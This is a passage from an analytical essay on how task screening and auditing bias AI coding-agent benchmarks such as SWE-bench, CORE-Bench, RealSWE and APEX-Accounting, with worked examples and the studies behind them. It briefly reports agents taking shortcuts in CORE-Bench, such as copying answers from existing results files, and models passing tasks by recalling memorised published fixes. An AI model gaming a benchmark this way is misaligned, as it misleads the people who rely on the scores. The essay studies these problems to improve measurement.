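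Dan and colleagues list memorisation among the limits of their work because the fixes in SWE-Bench Pro were public before the models were trained. They cut off internet access, which stops an agent from looking up a fix but not from remembering one. Better evidence that the revised tasks are solvable comes from engineers who solved them without having seen the reference solution. Terminal-Bench is less exposed to memorisation because contributors write new tasks for it. However, it gives agents internet access, and its maintainers had to remove two tasks from version 3.0 because the solutions had become public.

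### Why auditing only failures raises scores

An audit of failed tasks can find correct work that the tests rejected, but not incorrect work that they accepted, because that work was counted as a success. Its corrections therefore only raise the measured success rate.

In December 2025, CORE-Bench's builders rechecked the Claude Opus 4.5 answers that had been marked wrong. Some tasks were underspecified, and some allowed no margin for tiny rounding differences. The builders regraded eight answers as correct and removed one task whose data was no longer online, and the model's score rose from 78% to 95%.

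Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, used language models to search the logs of both failed and successful runs, and checked the flagged cases by hand. In failed runs, they looked for correct answers that had been marked wrong. In successful runs, they looked for agents that had not really reproduced the task's paper or had calculated the wrong thing. In all runs, they checked whether the agent could have copied the answer from an existing results file. Of the original 45 tasks, they found errors in 15 and shortcuts in 20.

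On the revised benchmark of 39 tasks, Opus 4.5 with the same scaffold scored 89.7%, about five points below its score after the first audit. With so few tasks, ten of them new, the drop could easily be due to chance. Another agent solved all 39, so shortcuts can't have been the main reason for high scores on CORE-Bench. But the builders had missed 20 tasks with shortcuts while they were looking only at failures.

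The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns makers of medical tests about the same error, which statisticians call discrepant resolution. A manufacturer compares a new test with an existing one and uses a more accurate method to recheck only the cases where the two disagree. It assumes that both tests are right when they agree, but both can be wrong about the same patient. The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate a test's accuracy by rechecking only the disagreements, and it tells manufacturers to recheck at least some of the cases where the tests agree.

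An agent that submits a patch is in the position of the new test. If the hidden tests reject the patch, there is a disagreement to investigate, but nobody investigates a patch they accept, even though it may be wrong and the tests too weak to catch it. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) identifies one common cause. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developer changed in the original fix, so a patch can break another part of the program and still pass.

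Yao and colleagues counted such cases with TestJack, a system that audits only successful runs. One language model compares a passing patch with the instructions and writes new tests for requirements that the patch may have missed. TestJack keeps a test only if the reference solution passes it and the agent's patch fails it. A second model then checks that the instructions asked for the tested behaviour. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol twice on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of these 1,000 runs, 805 passed the official tests, and TestJack rejected 61 of those.

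To illustrate how each kind of audit affects a score, suppose that 59.4% of the 195 failed runs were on faulty tasks, the rate OpenAI found for o3. The true rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is unknown. At the assumed rate, an audit of failures would discard 116 runs.

| Audit | Passes | Runs counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 805 | 1,000 | 80.5% |
| Failures only | 805 | 884 | 91.1% |
| Passes only | 744 | 1,000 | 74.4% |
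| Both | 744 | 884 | 84.2% |

Auditing only the failures shrinks the denominator without changing the number of passes, so the score can only rise. Here it rises by more than ten points, while a full audit would have raised it by less than four. The unaudited score of 80.5% is closer to the fully audited score than either half-audited score is, because the two kinds of fault partly cancel out. Correcting only one kind can therefore make a benchmark less accurate.

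Checking passes as well as failures may matter more on longer tasks. TestJack rejected 7.6% of passes on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-Bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose builders wrote their own tests to avoid weak ones. When a task has many requirements, its tests are more likely to miss one. But TestJack's verdicts are uncertain. On three of the benchmarks, a cheaper version of the system, which reuses new tests across different agents' patches, agreed with the full version on only about half of the passes that it rejected. Yao and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to underspecified instructions. Their audit also checks only passes, so their corrected scores are probably too low.

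OpenAI's work on SWE-bench Verified was one-sided twice. The 2024 form had no separate rating for low-coverage tests, and the 2026 audit selected tasks that o3 often failed. OpenAI did not publish a corrected score on the remaining 418 tasks, so the second audit inflated nothing, but anyone who drops the 82 faulty tasks and recalculates will get the one-sided result. (When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro later in 2026, it did include low-coverage tests among the faults.)

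Auditing only the tasks that one agent fails can also distort comparisons between agents. Suppose 20 of 100 tasks have tests that require a name that the task doesn't state. Agents A and B each solve 70 of the other 80 tasks. Each also passes ten of the faulty tasks by guessing the name, but A and B pass different ones, so both score 80%. If the builder audits A's failures and removes the ten faulty tasks among them, A has 80 passes out of 90, or 89%. Those ten are the faulty tasks that B passed, so B drops to 70 out of 90, or 78%.

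Reviewers' mistakes also raise the failing agent's score, because removing any task it failed does so, whether or not the task was faulty. The sound tasks removed by mistake are mostly hard ones, because those are the sound tasks that agents tend to fail. Suppose a benchmark has 50 short tasks and 50 long ones, all of them sound, and an agent fails five of the short ones and 30 of the long ones. If reviewers wrongly judge one in five of the failed tasks to be faulty, they will discard one short task and six long ones, and the agent's score will rise from 65% to about 70%.

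## Curated task sets that came out as hard as their source, or harder

OpenAI's screen left SWE-bench with a much smaller share of long tasks, but three benchmarks published in 2026 each cut down a larger pool of tasks and ended up with a set at least as hard as that pool. TerminalWorld and APEX-Accounting picked hard tasks on purpose, but RealSWE did not, so it is the better test of whether well-described tasks tend to be easy.

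### RealSWE's harder survivors

RealSWE measures how agents cope with sparse requests by removing information from the descriptions of existing tasks. Kim and colleagues could only remove information that was already there, so they needed tasks whose descriptions contained every kind of information on their list. A bug report had to include the failure, the desired behaviour, steps to reproduce the bug, the software environment and some further context. A feature request needed only the feature, the motivation for it and some further context.

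The pool was all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 729 from SWE-Bench Pro. Only 302 had everything on the list. Another 101 bug reports lacked only the environment details, which the researchers filled in from each task's container. They then dropped 22 tasks because a language model had sorted their text into the wrong categories, which left 381.

| | Kept (381 tasks) | Dropped (848 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
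| Solved by DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 63.0% |
| Lines edited in the reference solution, mean | 134 | 94 |
| Lines edited in the reference solution, median | 62 | 38 |

The nine-point gap in solve rates is about three standard errors, so it's unlikely to be due to chance. Kim and colleagues conclude that their selection did not favour easier or smaller tasks.

That conclusion holds for the pool as a whole, but the pool mixes two benchmarks, and SWE-Bench Pro is much harder than SWE-Bench Verified. If the screen kept a larger share of Pro than of Verified, the surviving set would be harder even if the screen favoured easier tasks within each benchmark. The paper doesn't compare kept and dropped tasks within each benchmark, but its other figures give a partial answer.

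The screen kept 189 of the 384 feature requests (49%) but only 192 of the 845 bug fixes (23%), probably in part because feature requests had fewer criteria to meet. Pro supplied 316 of the 384 feature requests. Among the kept tasks, feature requests were larger and harder, averaging 187 edited lines and a 48.3% solve rate, against 82 lines and 59.4% for bug fixes. If the dropped tasks of each type had been exactly like the kept ones, the dropped set would still have averaged 106 lines and a 56.8% solve rate, because feature requests make up a smaller share of it. Task type therefore accounts for about 28 of the 40 lines separating the kept and dropped sets, but only about three of the nine percentage points between their solve rates.

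The other six points could easily come from the mix of benchmarks. Django makes up nearly half of SWE-bench Verified and 22.5% of the dropped tasks, while no project makes up more than 12.3% of the kept ones. The screen therefore dropped at least 80% of the Django tasks, compared with 69% of the whole pool. Pro tasks also had an advantage, because the researchers read each description together with requirements that Pro's builders had added. Those requirements describe the expected behaviour, which many bug reports leave out.

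How lopsided would the selection have to be to explain the whole gap? Suppose DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 80% of the Verified tasks. It solves 60.2% of the pool, so it must solve about 47% of the Pro tasks. The mix of benchmarks would then produce all nine points if the screen had kept 41% of Pro and 17% of Verified. That is a large imbalance, but a believable one given that at most 20% of the Django tasks survived. (The paper does show that at least 45% of the kept tasks come from Pro, since that many are not in Python and all of Verified is.)

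So RealSWE doesn't show whether its screen favoured hard or easy tasks within either benchmark. Anyone with task-level results could find out by splitting them by source, because the released tasks have their original identifiers.

Even a clean result would be weak evidence about screens like OpenAI's, because Kim and colleagues checked whether certain kinds of information were present, not whether the text was clear or the tests fair. A report can contain all five kinds of information and still be vague, and a one-sentence request can be fairly clear, such as one to add a `skip-checks` option to Django's `runserver` command. Requiring full descriptions may also favour large tasks, if people write more about bigger changes. The Verified half of the pool had already lost most of its long tasks in 2024, so it is an easy standard to beat.

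### Choosing hard tasks on purpose

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TerminalWorld*, turned public recordings of developers' command-line sessions into tasks. Language models wrote the instructions and tests, and automatic checks reduced the collection to 1,530 tasks. The researchers then picked 200 for human review, roughly preserving the mix of categories but deliberately choosing more complex tasks within each.

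Reference solutions in this Verified subset average 14.8 commands, about 23% more than the 12.0 in the full set. Almost all of the increase comes from which tasks were selected within each category. The subset's mix of categories is slightly different, but applying that mix to the full set's averages raises 12.0 only to 12.1. Within categories, the average rose from 9.8 commands to 14.4 for version-control tasks but fell slightly for cloud tasks.

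Four of the researchers ran each reference solution step by step and checked that the instructions stated everything the tests required. They repaired broken environments where they could. They don't report how many tasks failed this review, and the review may have rejected long tasks more often than short ones. If so, the deliberate choice of long tasks more than offset that effect.

The number of commands is a rough guide to difficulty, because agents that solved a task typically used quite different commands from the reference solution (median overlap 21.4%). Chu and colleagues also ran agents only on the 200 tasks, so their solve rate can't be compared with one for the full set.

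The full set of 1,530 tasks may be easier than the developer recordings it came from. Of the roughly 3,500 tasks that failed the last automatic stage, the pipeline rejected about 61% as infeasible, and about 37% hit a cost limit, which long tasks probably do more often. The Verified subset is harder than the full set, but nobody has shown that it is harder than the original recordings.

The tasks in APEX-Accounting were selected more aggressively for difficulty. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to create AI training and test data, built the set with the finance software company Ramp. Each task takes place in a "world", an invented company with its own accounts and files. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) report starting with 599 candidate tasks written by accountants. They first removed 24 tasks where the right response was to refuse or ask for missing information,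 because there were few of them and an agent would have needed a person to reply to it.

Leading models scored well on the tasks that remained, so the team kept only the hardest worlds. It ran Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the candidates, then ranked every world with at least 16 approved tasks by the models' average score on its 16 hardest. The ten lowest-scoring worlds make up the 160-task benchmark, and the team released a sample from the eleventh. The best model now meets 56.4% of the grading criteria.

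After this selection, independent accountants solved 20 of the tasks from scratch, and their answers conflicted with the reference answer on only one. With so small a sample, the true rate of faulty tasks could still be as high as 25%, but the result makes it unlikely that most of the hardest tasks were broken.

### How two screens can cancel out

*A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a paper on benchmarks for tool-using agents, lists validity and difficulty as separate requirements for a benchmark. Screening for validity tends to remove long tasks, for the reasons given earlier, and screening for difficulty removes easy ones. Applying both screens can leave the average difficulty unchanged.

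Take an invented pool of 100 tasks, 60 short and 40 long. As in SWE-bench, the long ones are more often faulty.

| | Clear and fairly tested | Unclear or unfairly tested |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 45 (the difficulty screen removes 21) | 15 (the validity screen removes all) |
| Long | 16 (all stay) | 24 (the validity screen removes all) |

Long tasks make up 40% of the pool. The validity screen leaves 61 tasks, 16 of them long, so their share falls to 26%. The difficulty screen then removes 21 short tasks, and the share of long tasks returns to 40%. Someone comparing only average task length before and after curation would conclude that it had changed nothing.

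But the long tasks are not the same ones as in the pool, where 24 of the 40 had unclear instructions or unfair tests. All 24 were removed. Some were broken, so removing them improved the set. Others may have been hard because somebody had to work out what was wanted before starting. The difficulty screen removed only short, clear tasks, so it did not add more tasks of that kind to replace them.

The same thing happened in APEX-Accounting, where an agent no longer has to notice that a request can't be completed as it stands. The remaining tasks are hard mostly because they require accounting judgement. In the low-scoring runs that Benchek and colleagues classified, reasoning errors made up between 59% and 79% of each leading model's failures. The 24 removed tasks were only 4% of the candidates, so they can't have affected the average much, but they were the only ones designed to test whether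 a model would ask for clarification.

Benchmark builders often screen out easy tasks as well as faulty ones, as Terminal-Bench 3's reviewers did with submissions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *OmniStepBench* from 22 existing benchmarks. They first removed tasks for which they couldn't define a required output or a reliable way to grade it, then removed easy tasks, and finally balanced the categories by hand, ending with 233 tasks.

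Selecting tasks for difficulty based on agents' results can raise the share of faulty tasks that a validity screen had lowered, because a broken task looks hard. In the invented pool, suppose the validity reviewers miss eight of the 39 faulty tasks, which then make up 12% of the 69 tasks left after review. If the builder keeps the 30 tasks with the lowest pass rates, and no agent can pass a faulty one, all eight stay and their share rises to 27%.

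Older evidence of this effect comes from language-understanding tests. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) removed questions that were easy for a chosen model. Human annotators had disagreed about the answers to a disproportionate number of the remaining questions. Disagreement doesn't prove that the official answer is wrong, but it means that comparisons between models depended heavily on the most disputed questions.

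One remedy is to set both a lower and an upper limit on the pass rate. *ProgAgent* (2026), which prepares tasks for training agents, first audits and repairs them, then keeps a task only if DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeds in some of its eight attempts but in fewer than 80% of them, at each of four sizes of the task. This filter removed 35 of 250 tasks. The lower limit removes tasks that nobody can pass, but it also removes sound tasks that are too hard for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which would be the most useful ones in a benchmark for stronger agents.

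Another option is to judge difficulty partly from the task itself. *ContextBench* (2026), which tests how well coding agents find the relevant code, drops tasks that most models solve and tasks that need fewer than about four separate pieces of code. The second rule doesn't favor broken tasks, because it doesn't depend on whether agents passed.

### Tasks chosen because particular models failed them

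Selecting tasks by a model's results also biases the benchmark against that model. Suppose agents A and B each solve 60 of 100 tasks, including 45 that both solve. If a builder keeps only the 40 tasks that A failed, A's score falls from 60% to 0%, while B's falls from 60% to 38% (15 of 40).

Phang and colleagues tested this by using 18 models to filter four sets of questions. Stronger filters produced harder sets for nearly every model. On one set, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but none exceeded 45% after one of the strongest models was used as the filter. Models built on the same base as the filter lost the most, and the ranking of the others changed with the choice of filter. Some of those changes in ranking were probably noise, because guessing would score about 33% on that set and the models' scores were clustered just above that.

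Those were short multiple-choice questions. An agent task can go wrong in many more ways, so two models may fail different tasks more often, which would increase the penalty for the filtering model. But a model's results also vary more between attempts on long tasks, which reduces the penalty because some of the failures used for selection were bad luck.

OmniStepBench illustrates how much luck can affect filtering by difficulty. Liu and colleagues dropped any single-step task that Qwen3.5-27B solved in all three trials, but a task that the model solves 90% of the time still has a 27% chance of surviving that rule. In the finished benchmark, Qwen3.5-27B scored 85.8% on the single-step text tasks. Differences in the agent software or the scoring may have contributed to this score, but the rule evidently did not leave a set that was hard for the model used for filtering.

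Tasks that are hard for one model are also not reliably hard for a better one. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) removed legal multiple-choice questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, Haiku 4.5 got 20.4% right from the options alone, while GPT-5.6 got 51.5%.

Benchek and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may have lowered the scores of the three models used for filtering and of others in the same families. They argue that it didn't determine the ranking, because Claude Fable 5, the successor to one filtering model, came first and GPT-5.6 Sol, the successor to another, came third. Those placements show that the penalty wasn't overwhelming, but both models could still have lost points.

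Their public sample allows a rough check because it comes from the easiest of the eleven worlds. If the filter had made the other ten worlds harder for every model equally, all the models should gain about the same amount on the public sample. On average, the four models from the families used for filtering (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) scored 10.2 points higher on it than on the main benchmark, while the other five scored 3.1 points higher.

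This is consistent with a penalty for the model families used in the filter, but the evidence is thin because the sample has only ten tasks, all set in one law firm. The two groups' gains also overlap, since Grok 4.5, from outside those families, gained 10.3 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the filters, gained only 4.6. Still, even a two-point penalty would matter near the top of the table, where GPT-5.6 Sol is 1.1 points behind Muse Spark 1.1 from Meta, which had no model in the filter.

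## What the surviving tasks leave out of real work

Brand and Denain concluded in 2025 that SWE-bench Verified tests a "somewhat biased subset of real-world coding", because its issues are clearly written and each has a well-defined solution. They consider this selection necessary for evaluating models, but note that engineers also design features, restructure old code and work from vague requests. They cite an Amazon analysis in which 87% of the benchmark's tasks were bug fixes, 9% were feature requests and 4% were refactorings (changes that reorganise code without altering what it does).

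Clear issues can be realistic. Other researchers objected that some SWE-bench issues suggest a fix, which gives away part of the answer. Brand and Denain reply that many open-source projects ask for suggested fixes in their issue forms, so these hints are a normal part of bug reports. Whether the benchmark is realistic therefore depends on which requests it is meant to represent. Developers normally send detailed issues to the maintainers of popular projects, but most don't write such detailed requests to a coding agent.

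### What developers ask coding agents to do

Kim and colleagues measured this difference when they built RealSWE. They started from SWE-chat, a public collection of more than 6,000 sessions between developers and coding agents, and took only the first request from each. After dropping small talk, pasted model output and anything else that wasn't a request for programming work, they had 718 prompts. They then used a language model to sort the contents of these prompts and of 1,229 problem statements from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro into the same categories.

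In 88% of the real prompts, the developer gave the problem and at most some incidental context, such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the benchmark statements were that sparse. In tone, 87% of the prompts were casual, while 94% of the statements were formal.

The difference in length is much smaller. Real prompts averaged 1,427 characters, while the averages for four benchmarks ranged from 1,672 to 2,776. So some developers must be writing long prompts that don't state what result they want, perhaps because they paste in an error log.

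The 88% figure probably understates how much information agents have. Kim and colleagues ignored everything a developer wrote after the first request. They also left out project files, where many developers keep standing instructions for agents.

### Which missing information lowers scores

Kim and colleagues then rewrote their 381 fully described tasks to resemble real prompts. They kept only the problem statement in 278 of them, and the problem and incidental context in the rest. The code and the reference solution stayed the same. The success rate fell for all seven models they tested, by 6.4 percentage points on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%, and MiniMax M3, the weakest, fell from 34.1% to 30.1%.

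The order of the models changed too. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, overtaking models that included Qwen3.7 Plus, which costs about 2.5 times as much per task. Someone choosing between MiMo and Qwen from the original scores might have paid more for a model that was no better on realistic requests.

To find out which changes mattered, Kim and colleagues made them one at a time with four of the models.

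| Type of task | Change to the request | Average change in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | Casual wording, same information | 0.0 points |
| Bug fix | Incidental context, software environment and steps to reproduce removed | −1.8 points |
| Bug fix | Desired behaviour removed as well | a further −8.0 points |
| Feature request | Casual wording, same information | −1.8 points |
| Feature request | Motivation removed | −3.4 points |

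Wording had no statistically significant effect. Removing the desired behaviour caused a significant loss for all four models, while removing the motivation did so for only one. So nearly all of the drop on bug fixes came from leaving out what the program should do instead. Kim and colleagues found that only 5% of real prompts state the desired behaviour of a bug fix or the motivation for a feature.

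OpenAI's reviewers also looked for roughly this information, the desired behaviour, when they rated the clarity of each issue. A clarity screen therefore favours tasks that include the information that helps agents most and that developers usually leave out.

Some of the 6.4-point drop may not reflect worse work, because the hidden tests still check for what the original issue asked for. If a developer writes only that a server crashes on empty input, an agent could reasonably return either an empty result or an error message, but the tests may accept only one. In other cases, the agent could work out the right behaviour from how the rest of the program handles empty input, so a failure is the agent's fault. The results don't separate these cases, so an unknown part of the drop is due to unfair grading.

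That part may be fairly small for feature requests. Removing the requirements and interface names that people had added to SWE-Bench Pro cut GPT-5's score by about two thirds. RealSWE's feature requests come mostly from the same benchmark, yet solve rates on them fell by only 3.7 points, compared with 9.1 for bug fixes. Kim and colleagues suggest that a feature request already describes the behaviour the user wants. If so, the rewritten versions probably still contain most of what the tests check.

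The 6.4-point drop also slightly overestimates the drop in ordinary use, because every rewritten request is sparse, while 12% of real requests are not. If there were no drop on that 12%, the average would be 5.6 points. Kim and colleagues did not test the strongest models then available, such as GPT-5.6 and Opus 5, which may be better at guessing what a user wants.

### Messy tasks

Real work is messy in ways other than vague instructions. In the 2025 study that introduced the time horizon, Kwa and colleagues gave METR's tasks a messiness score, which counts how many of 16 factors apply to a task. A review on the blog emptysqua.re picks out several of these factors: the agent can make mistakes that it can't undo, each attempt uses up a limited resource, it is hard to tell whether the agent's actions caused something to happen, and success is hard to measure.

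Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks than task length predicted, by about eight percentage points for each additional messiness factor. But when they split the tasks into a messier half and a tidier half, success rose at a similar rate in both. A benchmark of tidy tasks might therefore overstate what agents can do at a given time but still show fairly accurately how fast they are improving.

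The evidence for this comes only from fairly tidy tasks. METR's tasks had 3.2 messiness factors on average, and none had more than eight. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would involve between nine and 15. If each factor lowers an agent's success rate by eight percentage points, going from 3.2 factors to nine would lower it by about 46 points, but the study had no tasks messy enough to check that.

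Critics question how much benchmarks with such tidy tasks reveal about jobs. The newsletter Understanding AI argues that METR's tasks, like those in most AI benchmarks, are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. Workplace tasks are often connected to one another, many involve other people, and sometimes it isn't clear what needs doing. Careful writing can't get that last kind of work through a clarity screen, because deciding what to do is part of the work.

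In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the main researchers on the time horizon study accepts much of this. METR mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two. It tries to make them equally fair to humans and models, but the researcher concedes that selection bias is still possible. The tasks are all self-contained, and none involves going back and forth with a person. Time horizons also vary with the type of work. A follow-up study found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks.

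Even a modest change to the pool of tasks can alter the measured trend in time horizons. When METR (2026) revised its task suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty because it updated the pool without rigid selection criteria.

The January note also gives a reason why automatically graded tasks in particular tend to overestimate agents' real-world performance. AI companies use reinforcement learning to train models on tasks that a program can check, and any task that a benchmark can grade automatically could also be used for this training. To avoid overestimating performance, builders of automatically graded benchmarks have to create more realistic tasks than the companies use in training, which the note says is hard.

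If that's right, screening for valid tests keeps the type of task models have practised most. It also weakens the finding that models improve at similar rates on messy and tidy tasks, because most models in the 2025 study came out before companies relied heavily on this kind of training. The training could since have made models improve faster on tidy tasks than on messy ones.

### Tasks that need judgement

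METR's November 2026 update deals more directly with work that is hard to check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence on the abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, describes some of the results. METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in its original suite. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

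In one of the judgement tasks, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Neither task has an answer that a program could look up, so a screen that requires automatic tests would remove both.

Models are improving at evaluation design. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This seems to conflict with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can meet METR's bar without being one its staff would want. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. The 2025 result about similar rates of improvement therefore still lacks a clear test on the kind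 of work where it matters most.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares the company's agents with its employees' needs, examining how much coding agents speed up its research and where their performance is uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

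A success rate of 46% at two to four hours corresponds to a time horizon of roughly that length. On METR's tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of around 12 hours. The two figures come from different companies' models, and the tasks were chosen differently, so the ratio between the horizons doesn't measure realism. But the difference is in the same direction as OpenAI's finding, as reported by Newsroom America, that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite.

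People disagree about how to interpret that gap. Employees' requests may be vaguer, but the work may also be harder, or involve internal code that models have never seen. A clarity screen would account only for the part of the gap caused by vagueness. To measure that part, somebody would have to write up half of the employees' tasks as carefully as benchmark tasks and compare results between the two halves.

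### Passing the tests and being accepted

Maintainers also use judgement when they decide whether to merge an ordinary bug fix. In March 2026 METR reported a study in which maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed agents' patches as though deciding whether to merge them. Because one maintainer may reject a patch that another would merge, METR also had them review the original human patches, and divided the agents' acceptance rate by the rate for the human patches. For example, if maintainers accepted 80% of the human patches and 40% of an agent's, the agent's adjusted rate would be 50%.

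After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the automatic scores. The tasks had all passed OpenAI's screen, so most had clear instructions. Part of the gap may come from faulty patches that the tests missed. But maintainers also care whether code is readable, follows the project's conventions and will be easy to change later.

A fair automatic test can't check much of that. A test that required a naming style the issue didn't mention would be too strict, so a screen that removes such tests leaves a benchmark that measures little besides whether the program behaves correctly. This loss of realism would remain even if the screen removed long and short tasks at equal rates, because it affects every task that survives.

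The comparison is a little unfair to agents. A human developer whose patch falls short usually gets comments and revises it, but the agents had no chance to respond to the maintainers. Some rejected patches might have needed only a small correction. The 24 points are better evidence of how often an agent's first attempt is ready to merge than of how often an agent could produce a mergeable patch after revision.

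### Finding the relevant material

Even when a request is clear, an employee still has to find the relevant documents. Benchmark builders often remove this step by packaging each task with the files it needs. In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) measured how much difference this makes, using a real company's donated records, which they rewrote to hide its identity.

Two experts, each with more than ten years in the pharmaceutical industry, wrote eight tasks from real events at the company. For each task, an agent received either everything the employee in that job could have seen, which was hundreds of files, or only the files one of the experts had picked out, typically nine. Hua and Lian ran three agents under both conditions, 192 runs in all, and graded them on the same 72 criteria.

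| | Everything the employee could see | Files picked by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria met | 68.0% | 76.7% |
| Agent read enough evidence to meet the criterion | 72.8% | 90.4% |
| Criteria met once the agent had read that evidence | 84.2% | 82.7% |
| Files and records read per run | 28.6 | 15.2 |

The agents did better with the experts' files because they found the evidence more often. Once they had found it, they did about equally well in both conditions. The 8.7-point difference has a wide 95% interval (1.0 to 15.6 points) because there were only eight tasks, but the difference was positive for seven of them.

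Picking the files for the agents also hid some of the difference between them. Claude Opus 5 led Grok 4.6 by 14.2 points when both had to search all the files, but by 7.7 points when both had the experts' selections. Hua and Lian conclude that much of Opus 5's advantage was in finding evidence. A comparison of task difficulty would not have revealed this effect, because picking the files removed no tasks and left the work after the search just as hard.

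Sometimes the selection made a task harder. On one task, which involved defending a validation, agents scored lower with either expert's files than with the full set, even though they found the listed evidence just as often. Hua and Lian suspect that the experts left out records that an agent needs to understand the evidence. Experts can easily forget what a newcomer would have to look up, and the result resembles an underspecified task.

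Switching from one expert's selection of files to the other's for the same task also changed the pass rate by 6.6 points on average, although neither expert's selections were much easier overall. If the choice of files caused all of that change, a score on one task would depend noticeably on who had prepared the task, even with clear instructions and fixed grading criteria.

Some of the 6.6 points must be luck, however. The experts picked the same files for three of the eight tasks, yet even on those tasks the scores differed by at least 1.2 points. Each expert's version of a task was run only six times. If agents had an independent 77% chance of passing each criterion, two identical versions would differ by about 6.5 points on average over that many runs. This rough estimate is probably too high if agents pass or fail some criteria every time, but it is close enough to 6.6 that more runs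 would be needed to tell how much the experts' choices mattered.

### Asking what the user meant

A clarity screen removes the tasks in which an agent most needs to ask a question. APEX-Accounting dropped the 24 tasks that required the agent to refuse or ask a question. RealSWE keeps its requests sparse but gives agents nobody to ask, which Kim and colleagues list as a limitation.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) removes information from the issues in SWE-bench Verified and lets the agent question a simulated user. Models had trouble telling complete instructions from incomplete ones, but when they did question the user, they obtained useful information and performed up to 74% better than in the version with no conversation. Knowing when to ask and using the answer well therefore seem to be separate skills, and a benchmark of clear tasks measures neither.

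Putting the vague tasks back would not measure what the surviving tasks leave out, and it could reward the wrong agents. Suppose 40% of requests have two equally plausible readings, and three agents each do correct work 80% of the time once they have the right reading. The first agent always guesses. The second asks whenever someone is there to answer. The third guesses on new work but has memorised the published fixes for the benchmark's tasks, so it picks the reading the tests expect.

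| | Screened benchmark | Unscreened benchmark, nobody to ask | New work with a colleague available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 80% | 64% | 64% |
| Asks | 80% | 64% | 80% |
| Remembers the fixes | 80% | 80% | 64% |

Scores on the screened benchmark don't distinguish the three agents. The unscreened benchmark ranks the agent with the memorised fixes first, but that agent does no better than the guesser on new work. Choosing an agent by its unscreened score would give worse results, on average, than picking one of the three at random.

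The best argument for screening out vague tasks, even when realism matters, is that grading them against a single interpretation rewards lucky guesses or memorization and doesn't measure how well an agent handles vagueness.

Models may have memorized some solutions, as GPT-5.2's knowledge of the unstated `edit_only` parameter suggests, and this concern isn't limited to SWE-bench. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* claims that models' training data contains solutions to about a third of the tasks in HCAST, a collection METR uses to estimate time horizons, and that almost two thirds of the tasks are at some risk of contamination. If such a task is also vague, an agent that has seen the solution has an advantage that wouldn't help with a new request.

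Clean tasks matter even more when an agent has to be highly reliable. According to the January 2026 note for METR, some work is worth automating only if an agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. If 2% of a benchmark's tasks are broken, a perfect agent would score 98%, and METR's method would give every model a 99%-reliability time horizon of zero. The note estimates that measuring this horizon properly would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. The tasks would also have to be realistic, because 300 tidy ones could easily omit the difficulties that would make an agent fail in actual use.

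## Ways to keep hard tasks without keeping broken ones

A builder who finds a fault in a long task doesn't have to discard it. They may be able to repair the task, or grade it in a way that accepts more than one correct result. If the builder has already removed long tasks, reweighting the remaining tasks can restore the original mix of short and long ones. Publishing the rejected tasks, with the reasons for rejecting them, at least lets readers judge the bias.

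| Remedy | What it preserves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | The long tasks themselves | Labour on every task, new mistakes, and sometimes the judgement that the task required |
| Different grading | Tasks with several good answers | Expert time, and graders who disagree |
| Reweighting | The original mix of short and long tasks | Precision, and reliance on an assumption that is hard to check |
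| Fuller reporting | Evidence about what the screen removed | Little money, but the headline score stays biased |

### Repairing tasks instead of discarding them

Scale AI, which produces training and test data, designed SWE-Bench Pro to keep hard tasks even when their original descriptions were poor. It excluded very small fixes, and the reference solutions average 107 lines across four files. Developers often leave incomplete notes on changes of that size. According to its announcement of the benchmark, Scale had experts add the missing information rather than drop these tasks.

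In *SWE-Bench Pro*, people wrote a problem statement for each task in the style of a GitHub issue, along with a list of requirements based on the hidden tests. For example, if a test checks for an exact error message, the requirements include that message. When a task calls for new functions or classes, the instructions also list the names the tests use. Reviewers deleted individual tests that were irrelevant or too broad, and dropped a task only if no usable tests remained.

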